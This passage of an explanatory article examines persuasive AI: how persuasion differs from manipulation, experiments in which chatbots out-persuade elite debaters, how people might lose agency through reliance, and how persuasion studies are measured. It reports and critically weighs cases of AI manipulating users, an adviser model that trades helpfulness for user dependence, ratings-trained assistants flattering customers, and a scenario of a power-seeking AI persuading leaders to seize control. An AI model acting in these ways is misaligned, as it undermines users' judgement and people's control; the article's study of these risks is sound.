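# Persuasive AI: how its power is measured, and whether it could lead people to give up their agency

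## What do persuasion, agency and dependence mean?

Persuasive AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that change people's beliefs, feelings about an issue or actions by communicating with them. Most are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and most of the communication is written conversation. Campaigns, charities, advertisers and governments all have uses for them. Interest has grown since experiments began to show that chatbots can change minds more effectively than skilled people can. There is also a worry, extending beyond elections and advertising, that people will give up control over their own beliefs and choices to an AI system, or to whoever runs it, in return for knowledge and power, and will be unable to regain that control.

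### How a chatbot comes to argue for something

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as they want. The model can argue for a position because someone instructs it to, because someone trained it to, or without any prompting.

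The simplest way to make a model persuasive is to instruct it to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prompted ordinary commercial models to argue for a given policy by supplying information. Training a model to persuade takes more work. Some of the 19 models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* had gone through post-training aimed explicitly at persuasion.

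Persuasion is harder to define when nobody has asked the model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which users brought everyday questions, on topics such as mental health and marketing, to one of five models with minimal instructions. At least one of 40 listed persuasive techniques appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of the replies people had written to the same questions on Reddit. The list includes logical appeals and encouragement, so any reply that gives a reason for its advice counts, and the study did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. It does show that ordinary advice from a chatbot has much the same form as an attempt to persuade.

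An AI system can change someone's mind without anyone having planned it. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, though nobody at Google had meant it to suggest this. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses the case to explain why it leaves intention out of its definition of AI persuasion, "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". Persuasion between people normally involves a speaker who intends to persuade. It is hard to know whether a language model has any such intention, and the effect on the listener can be the same either way.

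### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take a drug. If she explains what the drug does and how well it has worked for others, and he agrees for those reasons, she has persuaded him rationally. If she tells him it has no side effects when she knows it does, she has deceived him. If she lets him see that a refusal will upset her, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her though he isn't convinced it is the best option, she has manipulated him. If she threatens to have him locked up unless he takes it, she has coerced him. A version of this example comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses at length.

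Coercion is the easiest of these to distinguish because it changes a person's options, by attaching a threat to one of them. The other forms of influence leave the options unchanged and affect how the person sees or weighs them.

The remaining terms overlap, and writers define them differently. In the wide sense, which is the usual one in AI research, persuasion is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that comes about through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, while rational persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses these definitions and treats deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Others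 use "persuasion" only for the honest kind, as Simon (2026) does in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasting it with manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. One well-known account, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits subliminal messages well, but it has trouble explaining nagging, because the target knows what is happening. Another view defines manipulation as trickery that leads people into faulty beliefs, feelings or reasons. That covers guilt trips, but peer pressure need not involve a trick. Other accounts define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a doctor's displeasure. Several philosophers describe it as "trickery or pressure" without claiming to know what the two have in common.

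El-Sayed and colleagues needed a definition of manipulation they could apply to a machine's output. They count an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user believes, prefers or does; it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the user's own decision-making. Unlike many philosophical definitions, theirs does not require the manipulator to intend the influence.

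A single conversation often mixes rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review of persuasion and deception by language models, describes a subtler case, in which a speaker misleads using only true facts, by choosing which ones to mention.

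An experiment that measures how much people's opinions changed does not show what changed them. A large persuasive effect may come from good reasons, from bad reasons presented as good ones, or from both, and only some of these harm the person persuaded.

### What changes when someone is persuaded

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a charity's vaccination programme saves lives. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as approval of the charity or of public funding for it. An intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself, such as donating to the charity. A conversation can change any of these without changing the others. For example, many people approve of a charity and intend to give, but never do.

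In the 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues distinguished opinions, which are a person's usual answers to a question, from attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid something. Burtell and Woodside adopt this distinction and regard changes in attitude as the more dangerous effect of persuasion, because attitudes are closer to what people do. They also warn that someone can appear persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour. A donation made on the day is therefore stronger evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer given straight after a chat, and a habit of giving is stronger still.

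### Agency and the ways of giving it up

Agency is a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. Changing one's mind does not reduce it. A patient who weighs the doctor's evidence and agrees to take a drug has used his agency, which is why many ethicists regard rational persuasion as respectful even when it succeeds. Manipulation gets its result without the person's judgement or against it. It can also create reliance, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will depend on the manipulator's advice.

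People also hand over parts of their agency willingly, and the arrangements differ in how easily they can reverse them.

- **Delegation** means giving a task or decision to someone else while keeping the ability to check it and take it back. A shop owner who hires an accountant can read the books, ask questions and find another accountant.
- **Habitual deference** sets in when the checking stops. A driver who follows the satellite navigation without a glance at the road signs could still look at them, but no longer does.
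- **Irreversible transfer** leaves the person unable to take control back, because the skill has gone, because someone else now holds the power to refuse, or because the person's wishes have changed so much that they no longer want it back. A member of a closed sect who has given away their savings, broken with everyone outside and learned to treat doubt as a failing has come close to this.

"Selling one's agency" means transferring it irreversibly in exchange for some benefit. Asking a chatbot to book a train is not a sale, and neither is accepting its answer to a tax question without reading it, though a long habit of doing so might lead towards one. The word "sale" also suggests that both sides understand the bargain. Ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so if an AI system manipulated people into the exchange, it would be doubtful whether they had agreed to it.

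Dependence is reliance that has become hard or harmful to give up. It differs from deference, which is relying on something without checking it, and either can occur without the other. A person with diabetes depends on insulin but may measure every dose carefully, while a tourist may follow a museum guide without question but easily do without one afterwards. Dependence and deference reinforce each other when people stop checking for so long that they lose the ability to do without the help.

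### Two meanings of superhuman persuasion

An AI system is superhuman at persuasion in a weak sense if it does better than the best human persuaders at a given task, and in a strong sense if it could get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything.

There is good evidence for the weak sense. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let the debaters choose the policy issues. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents still did not support the policy after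 talking to an AI, and the study tested opinions on public policy, not decisions such as whether to hand over savings.

The case for persuasion in the strong sense rests mostly on analogies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interest, and adds that AI might find strategies as unforeseen as the moves programs used to beat the best players of the board game Go. The comparison with a child assumes that a future AI would have the same advantage over adults that adults now have over children, which is the point in dispute. Persuasion also differs from Go, which has fixed rules and which a player cannot quit without losing.

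Beating a debater is evidence that an AI is more persuasive than people in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense that nearly everyone would yield to it. Whether they would depends on the listeners and on how much any sequence of words can do to them. The debaters' defeat does show that conversation can achieve more than they managed, but it doesn't show how much more.

### How the worry spread

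Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* quoted a prediction by another forum writer, Wei Dai, that software would one day produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience, so that people could not join a discussion without risking their values. Kokotajlo expected a milder outcome, in which persuasion tools improved gradually, defences improved too, and society's ability to reason together suffered some damage. In 2021, *Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, described a scenario in which assistants were so dependable on everyday matters that users trusted them on questions they could not check. Barnes thought AI persuasion was less dangerous than AI systems pursuing their own goals.

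The idea reached a much larger public on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He thought this could "lead to some very strange outcomes", as Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). Altman did not say which sense of superhuman he meant. The experiments with debaters have since shown that AI is superhuman at persuasion in the weak sense, in text conversation.

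Two years later Altman described a different fear in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He worried about a single model that the whole world talks to and that, with no intention behind it, "just subtly convinces you of something". He distinguished this from criminals using AI and from AI that deliberately seizes power. Cowen replied that in his experience as a professor people were pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

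On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote that many people would "get one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. The phrase comes from video games, where it means being defeated by a single blow, and it suggests persuasion in the strong sense. Musk gave neither a definition nor an example, as EconoTimes noted in *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). A month later Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quoted both Altman's forecast and Musk's remark, looked for such effects in that autumn's American midterm elections, and found no sign that AI had swung the vote.

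## How could persuasion lead people to give up their agency?

The worry that people will sell their agency to an AI system, or to its owner, is a chain of claims, and a break at any point would stop the argument. In order, the claims are:

1. AI offers real gains in knowledge and power.
2. The AI system or its owner can persuade people to take those gains in exchange for some of their control.
3. Those who refuse the exchange fall behind those who accept it.
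4. Reliance on the system erodes the skill and standing that people would need to withdraw.
5. So control passes to the system or its owner for good.

Persuasion matters most in making the exchange attractive. The later steps could happen without it, and one influential account of how people might lose control involves no persuader.

### What the offer is, and who accepts it

The benefits of AI are easy to see. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can get a usable answer to a legal problem from a chatbot in a minute. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A contributor quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center expects digital assistants to give everyone a confidant who is always at hand with the right words, which only the rich and powerful used to have.

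Gains in power differ from gains in knowledge because power is largely relative. A patient can understand her illness better without taking anything from anyone else. A party that campaigns with a persuasive chatbot may win votes, but if every party does the same, much of the advantage cancels out, and any party that stops risks losing votes.

When an individual hands decisions to an AI assistant, they give up their own control. In a firm, a campaign or a government, the person who agrees to this often gives up someone else's. For example, a minister who lets an AI system decide benefit claims may gain speed and influence, while the claimants, who were not consulted, can no longer argue their case to an official.

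Offers also differ in honesty. If an offer describes its benefits and drawbacks correctly, whoever accepts it has had the chance to weigh them. Agreement counts for much less if the offer exaggerates the benefits or hides the drawbacks. Many cases fall in between. For example, a company might sell an accounting assistant that does everything advertised, without knowing how ten years of use will affect its customers' bookkeeping skills. Without ever having lied to them, it could then double the price once they can't manage on their own.

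In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) expects much of the exchange to happen in this undramatic way. Companies are building AI into email, word processors and workplace software, and Graeff predicts that the AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up". Part of the loss is moral, because people who cannot discuss how a system reached a decision tend to accept the decision, and so lose practice in deliberating and taking responsibility. Graeff adds that the bargain is not yet settled.

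### How persuasive would the AI need to be?

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describes an assistant that earns trust by being right about everyday matters, without needing extraordinary eloquence. Its users then let it summarise the news and end up locked in to the product. Barnes gave a 30% chance, which she called "very made-up", that such an assistant would be technically possible well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. A company could build a persuasive assistant without intending to, because training a model on customers' ratings tends to produce one that tells customers what they want to hear.

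Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft philosophy paper, McKenna similarly argues that people habitually look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, and suggests there may be limits on how persuadable they are. These arguments apply best to strangers and short exchanges, and less well to an assistant that someone has used every day for years. Barnes compares such an assistant's possible influence to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

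A mathematical result helps to explain why people accept arguments that they could in principle have found for themselves. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a choice of which true facts to mention. Suppose an estate agent knows 30 facts about a house and wants a buyer to be at least 80% sure that it is a good purchase. The agent chooses which facts to mention, and the buyer updates on those facts by the rules of probability. The problem is to determine whether any selection of facts would make the buyer at least 80% sure.

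The question is hard because the facts interact. "The owners want a quick sale" sounds like a bargain on its own, but like a warning next to "someone repainted the cellar last month", so the agent can't score each fact separately and add up the scores. Thirty facts allow over a billion selections, and each further fact doubles the number. Wojtowicz argued that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Checking a selection is easy by comparison, because once the agent has presented the facts, the buyer can work out directly how strongly they favour the house. Similarly, many people can follow a mathematical proof they would never have found.

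Wojtowicz's original proof that persuasion is NP-hard contained a mistake. It assumed that the persuader must make the listener completely certain, and *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that the problem is easy in that case. A true fact can only rule possibilities out, so if some selection of facts produces certainty, telling the listener every fact does too. Grastien then proved that the general problem is NP-hard after all, using a target short of certainty.

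The result concerns the worst cases, and Wojtowicz notes that many others are easy, such as when someone with many measurements shows only the favourable ones. The listener in the model also accepts each fact and never wonders what the speaker left out, though a sensible person would. A computer faces the same difficulty as a person, but it can try far more selections and may need only a good one, not the best. For some listeners and claims, no selection of facts would produce the belief the speaker wants, so the result doesn't support the idea that a clever enough AI could convince anyone of anything. It does suggest that a persuader has an advantage if they can search through more selections than the audience can. The audience won't discover this advantage by checking the argument, because that can confirm that the facts support the conclusion but not that the selection was fair.

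*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI system might not need to convince everyone if it could convince the right people. Lenin and Napoleon came to rule states with human abilities, so an AI system that was a little better could back several ambitious people at once and then focus on whoever was succeeding. A shorter route would be to win over the head of an AI company, whose models talk to almost a billion people and write code that runs nearly everywhere. In the post, a friend objects that there is something like an efficient market for power, and that a society, unlike a computer, which can be hacked suddenly, notices strange events, adapts and pushes back. The post replies that revolutions happen anyway, especially in crises, and that AI may well bring crises.

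Lenin and Napoleon are examples chosen because they succeeded, and many people with similar ambitions failed. Besides persuasion, Lenin had a party, Napoleon had an army, and both faced weak governments. The argument still shows that a takeover doesn't require superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, the power to get almost anyone to do almost anything. But it assumes an AI system that seeks power, and people could also give up their agency to a company that only wants to sell them a subscription.

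### What happens to those who refuse

The claim that those who refuse to rely on AI will fall behind is most convincing for organisations with rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that let AI make decisions, because AI decides faster, works without rest and costs little to copy. Armies and campaigns in close elections face similar pressure. The pressure on individuals varies. A freelance translator may have to use AI, while a retired teacher can ignore it and lose little. Graeff thinks opting out will be unrealistic for most people, and points out that elite families already limit their children's screen time, so the ability to refuse may become a privilege.

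A firm could, however, use AI for nearly everything and still keep control of it by employing people who can check its work and overrule it. Such a firm falls behind only if the checking costs more than it saves, and at a bank, checking might prevent a year of bad loans. Governments can also change the terms of competition. If every firm has to follow the same rule, as hauliers do with a speed limit, following it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. That makes regulation harder to pass, but not impossible.

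### Why leaving can cost more than refusing

People who rely on an AI system can become less able to do without it. In an invented example, the staff of a small import firm get 70% of customs forms right at the first attempt on their own, and 90% with an AI system. After several years of using the system they are out of practice, and would get only 50% right without it.

| | At the start | After years of reliance |
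|---|---|---|
| Forms right with AI | 90% | 90% |
| Forms right without AI | 70% | 50% |
| Cost of withdrawing | 20 points | 40 points |

The supplier can now ask for more. If each percentage point is worth £1,000 a year to the firm, the most it would sensibly pay has risen from £20,000 to £40,000, although the AI system has not improved. At any price between those two figures, the firm is worse off than if it had never started, but still better off paying than leaving. Instead of money, the supplier might ask for the firm's data, or for permission to act without anyone's approval.

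The firm has some protection if it can switch suppliers, because competition would hold the price down, though the staff still couldn't work unaided. The staff may also regain their lost skill. If a year's practice restored them to 70%, leaving would be expensive only for that year. And if they had done a few forms by hand every week, the firm might never have become dependent.

A supplier's system could also have an incentive to increase users' reliance on it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models an AI adviser that can only talk. In each round, the user either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The share of advice they follow grows when the adviser sends messages that encourage reliance, and may fall when it doesn't. The adviser is rewarded with the user's approval, and Oberman assumes that users who rely on the adviser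 more also approve of it more. So in each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance and increases later approval.

In Oberman's numerical example, a first message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units at once and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. The gains would make up for the loss after ten later rounds if later approval counted in full, but the example discounts approval by 5% a round, so it takes fifteen. The adviser that earns the most reward therefore builds reliance in a conversation of 16 rounds but never in one of 15, even though the system and its reward are the same. Oberman likens this to markets where changing supplier is costly, in which a firm can invest in winning customers and profit from them afterwards. The model leaves out users who take the advice as information and make their own plan. It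 also leaves out lost skill, which would be a further harm and could arise even if the adviser had nothing to gain from it.

To take decisions back from an AI, people need skill and enough standing that others will listen to them. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each decision that bypasses people weakens an institution's capacity for judgement, until people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and social standing to contest anything. For example, if a hospital board has approved an AI system's every recommendation for ten years, a member who wants to overrule the system has no record of having been right. Kulveit and colleagues add that this erosion can begin before AI can do the job, as students avoid training for work they expect to disappear and firms stop paying for the training.

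People often defer to AI in experiments, but this does not always reduce their agency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats deference as harmful only when it leads to a distorted view of reality, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect the person's own values.

### Does control pass for good?

By the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence nor temporary delegation meets that condition. On the smaller scale of a single business, the import firm has not lost control for good, because an expensive year of retraining would restore it. Similarly, a navy that stops teaching its officers to navigate by the stars can start again as long as someone keeps the textbooks.

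For people to lose control permanently, something has to make taking it back impossible, not just difficult. A whole society might lose a skill at the same time, leaving nobody to teach it. Whoever held control might use it to block any attempt to take it back. Or people might stop wanting it back. Persuasion could matter again here, since people who never want control back won't find out whether they can regain it. None of these possibilities follows from the claims about gains, competition and lost skill, which make a fair case that control could become hard to recover but a much weaker one that it would be gone for good.

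### Losing control without a persuader

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different route, which requires neither skilled persuasion nor an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of American economic output pays for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards.

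AI that did the same work more cheaply would remove the need for human labor. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens with less economic power would find it harder to make it listen. Each step could be a sensible decision by a firm or ministry. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. Persuasion is a secondary cause, for instance when AI finds psychological weaknesses faster than societies learn to guard against them.

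According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios of this kind assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. They also have to explain why people would fail to react during a process that might last decades. Kulveit and colleagues answer that losing power in one area weakens people's resistance in the others. That is plausible, but societies have reversed harmful trends that had money and political influence behind them, such as smoking.

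*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) similarly argues that an AI system can reduce its user's agency even when it does exactly what the user wants, because using it changes what the user wants. For example, someone who asks an assistant for careers that suit them may get a sound list, choose from it, and get a narrower list next time. They are satisfied each time, but their options shrink. In the paper's simulations, AI agents drastically changed the goals of simulated people whose values they could affect, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These people were simple learning programs, so the simulations show that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be among real people.

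People might also lose agency without noticing. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research in psychology and neuroscience that separates feeling in control from being in control, and they argue that AI could take away people's control while leaving them feeling that they still have it. They want designers to make preserving agency a goal in its own right. A system that only followed people's intentions might not protect their agency, because their intention to stay in control could change like any other. On either of these accounts, a test of how persuasive an AI system is would miss much of the danger.

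### Who gains influence

If persuasive AI does shift power, much of it could go to those who already have plenty. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside list money, technical expertise and personal data among what would decide who benefits. They warn that a ban on commercial use could leave persuasive AI to states and criminals.

Equal access would not fully solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company that supplies the best persuader to both sides of a dispute can still influence the result by deciding which positions its model will argue for. McKenna reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the marketplace of arguments, meaning the arguments available to a society when it discusses an issue. Few companies can afford to build leading models, and each could fill that market with arguments of its choosing. Even if these companies never lied and meant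 well, they would still decide which arguments most people encountered.

Cheap persuasion might also change what political leaders try to do. In the economic model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite that can shape public opinion chooses it instead of treating it as a fixed limit. A single elite pushes society towards an even split, because a divided public costs least to shift to the other side if the elite later needs a different policy. This prediction about incentives depends on opinion being as easy to steer as the model assumes.

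There is also a good case that persuasive AI could spread power more evenly. Large organisations can already afford advertising agencies, lobbyists and canvassers, so skilled persuasion at almost no cost may help small charities and grassroots campaigns more, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. A reader of the LessWrong post on slightly superhuman persuasion expected AI to have this effect by letting more people compete for power. Another replied that whoever owns the AI might use it to concentrate power instead.

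Which of them is right may depend on how often each side speaks to people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of a single conversation on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A small charity with a borrowed chatbot may get one conversation with a donor, whereas the company behind a popular assistant talks to its users every day and can learn from each exchange what persuades them. That advantage would shrink if people could easily switch between assistants or run one that no company controlled.

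### Is anything lost if people choose freely?

A free exchange may not be a loss. Everyone learns most of what they know from others. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be more rational to rely on experts than to think for oneself, and pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. McKenna takes the same view of persuasion by AI. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments for a tax cut and they change their mind after thinking the arguments over, they have responded to evidence, which does not seem irrational. People also lie, forget and make mistakes, so there is no general reason to trust AI less than people unless it is clearly less reliable.

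This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks reliance is degrading in itself. But trust in experts has safeguards that trust in an AI system may lack. A patient who defers to a doctor can get a second opinion from someone trained elsewhere, and the doctor can lose her licence. Other people still have the knowledge the patient lacks. McKenna considers what would happen if they didn't, using John Stuart Mill's view that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little of that. It matters little if one person can't explain why a belief is true, but something has gone badly wrong if nobody can. McKenna is undecided about the danger, because no one has shown step by step why people with access to AI would stop thinking and arguing for themselves.

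Mill also considered an extreme case of free exchange in *On Liberty* (1859), a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He defended people's right to run their own lives, even badly, but held that the law should not enforce such a contract. He wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because the reason for respecting a person's choices is his liberty, and this choice ends it.

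An AI subscription is very different from slavery. It covers only part of a person's life, and no court would force a customer who left to return. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a choice objectionable either. People may have children or donate a kidney, which are irreversible decisions that close off some options but leave them able to decide everything else. Mill's argument applies only when someone gives up the capacity to choose. It therefore counts against an exchange that leaves a person unable to question or leave the system, but has little bearing on one that only makes leaving difficult.

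If an assistant has spent years shaping what its user wants, the user's contentment is poor evidence of free consent, because the same influence may have produced both the wants and the contentment. But parents and teachers also shape what people want, and few would say that someone raised in a religion can't freely choose it. Some philosophers, including John Christman, ask whether a person would object to how a desire came about if they understood it. People would probably object if they learned that a company had trained its assistant to make them feel helpless without it, but probably not if they had come to love chess because an assistant taught it well. The test is hard to apply when the person would have to rely on the same assistant to find out what it had done. If they can go without the assistant for a month and then return to it, their agreement is better evidence of a free choice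 than that of someone who has never been able to try going without it.

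## How do experiments measure persuasion?

Most of what researchers know about how much a conversation changes people comes from randomised experiments, which work like drug trials. One group has a persuasive conversation, another has a neutral one, and the researchers compare the two groups afterwards.

### A standard study

The study of debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual procedure. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their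 agreement on the same three scales.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, explains that random assignment lets researchers read a difference between groups as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise. If participants could choose their conversation, those already wavering might pick the persuasive one, and their change of mind would look like an effect of the conversation.

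The chat on a neutral topic is an active control. It accounts for the effects of taking part, such as typing to a stranger for a quarter of an hour or answering the same question twice, but not for the effect of thinking about the issue, which might change some people's views whatever the persuader wrote. A balanced conversation on the same subject is a stricter control. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used one in a side experiment, where a chatbot praised social media to some people and described its pros and cons to others.

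### Calculating the effect

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings at the end:

Persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

In an invented example, both groups start with an average agreement of 40.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Unrelated conversation | 40 | 42 | +2 |

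The persuasive effect is 55 − 42 = 13 points. Without a control group, a researcher would have reported 15, including 2 points that would have appeared anyway. The error can be much larger in a study that recruits only people with extreme views. Some people who rate a policy at 5 today have misread the question or are in a bad mood, and would give a higher number tomorrow without any persuasion. This effect, called regression to the mean, affects both groups alike, so comparing them removes it.

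Real groups rarely start at exactly the same average. If the persuasion group had started at 41 and the control group at 39, the final difference would include the 2-point gap they started with. Researchers therefore adjust for each person's first rating. This also makes the estimate more precise, because a person's first rating usually predicts their second well.

Asking people for a rating beforehand could distort the results, because they may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no such problem in six studies. A later test on 13,163 American adults, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, found that asking first shrank effects consistently but slightly. If the same is true of conversations with AI,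 the standard design slightly understates persuasion.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread:

Standardised effect = persuasive effect ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

With a standard deviation of 30, the effect in the example is 13 ÷ 30 = 0.43 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines studies that used five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a count of who complied, so it needs a common unit of this kind. It uses a version called Hedges' g, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to overestimate the effect. The correction lowers the effect by about 2% in a study of 40 people and by almost nothing in a study of thousands.

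The drawback of standardising is that the result depends on who is in the sample. Among people who already hold similar views, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 13 points would be 0.65 standard deviations.

An effect of 13 points is an average change, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of them by 52 points and the rest not at all. Velez and colleagues expressed the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation in three ways: 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale, and a swing of 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. The vote swing sounds far more dramatic than the figure in standard deviations, although all three describe the same conversations.

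### How much confidence the number deserves

Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer, and researchers show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30, the interval around the 13 points runs from about 9 to 17. With 50 in each group, it runs from about 1 to 25, which is compatible with either a trivial effect or a very large one. Adjusting for first ratings narrows the interval. The interval covers only the error from random sampling, so a very large but badly designed study can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

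Researchers can also mislead themselves by analysing the data in many ways and reporting the most striking result. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and its makers test 20 separate subgroups. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, one subgroup on average will seem to show an effect by chance. Researchers can limit this problem through preregistration, which means publishing their hypotheses, main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. The plan may still be a poor one, but readers can see which results the researchers planned to look for. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments with human persuaders. They didn't preregister the follow-up survey months later, but they reused the same statistical models for it, which limited their choice of analysis.

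Not everyone in an experiment receives the treatment they are assigned. Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks it came up for only 60% of the people assigned to that chatbot. Those people had talked about money, jobs or the economy, and they may have differed from the other 40% to begin with, so dropping the 40% could bias the result. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. If the arguments moved the people who heard them by 5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the intention-to-treat effect would be 3 points. That figure estimates the effect of deploying such a chatbot, but it understates the effect on a person who hears the argument.

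People who leave halfway cause a similar problem. If 10 people in every 100 quit a persuasive chat in annoyance, with their views unchanged, and the other 90 move by 13 points, the true average is 11.7 points, but researchers who measure only those who stayed will get 13. In the study of debaters, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the comparison under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI still did better. In their earlier study of 19 models, they instead assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held.

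### Which outcomes prove the most

Studies of persuasion measure several different things, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

1. **Rated persuasiveness.** People say how convincing they found a message. They may admire a speech that leaves them unmoved, or change their minds because of a fact in a dull one.
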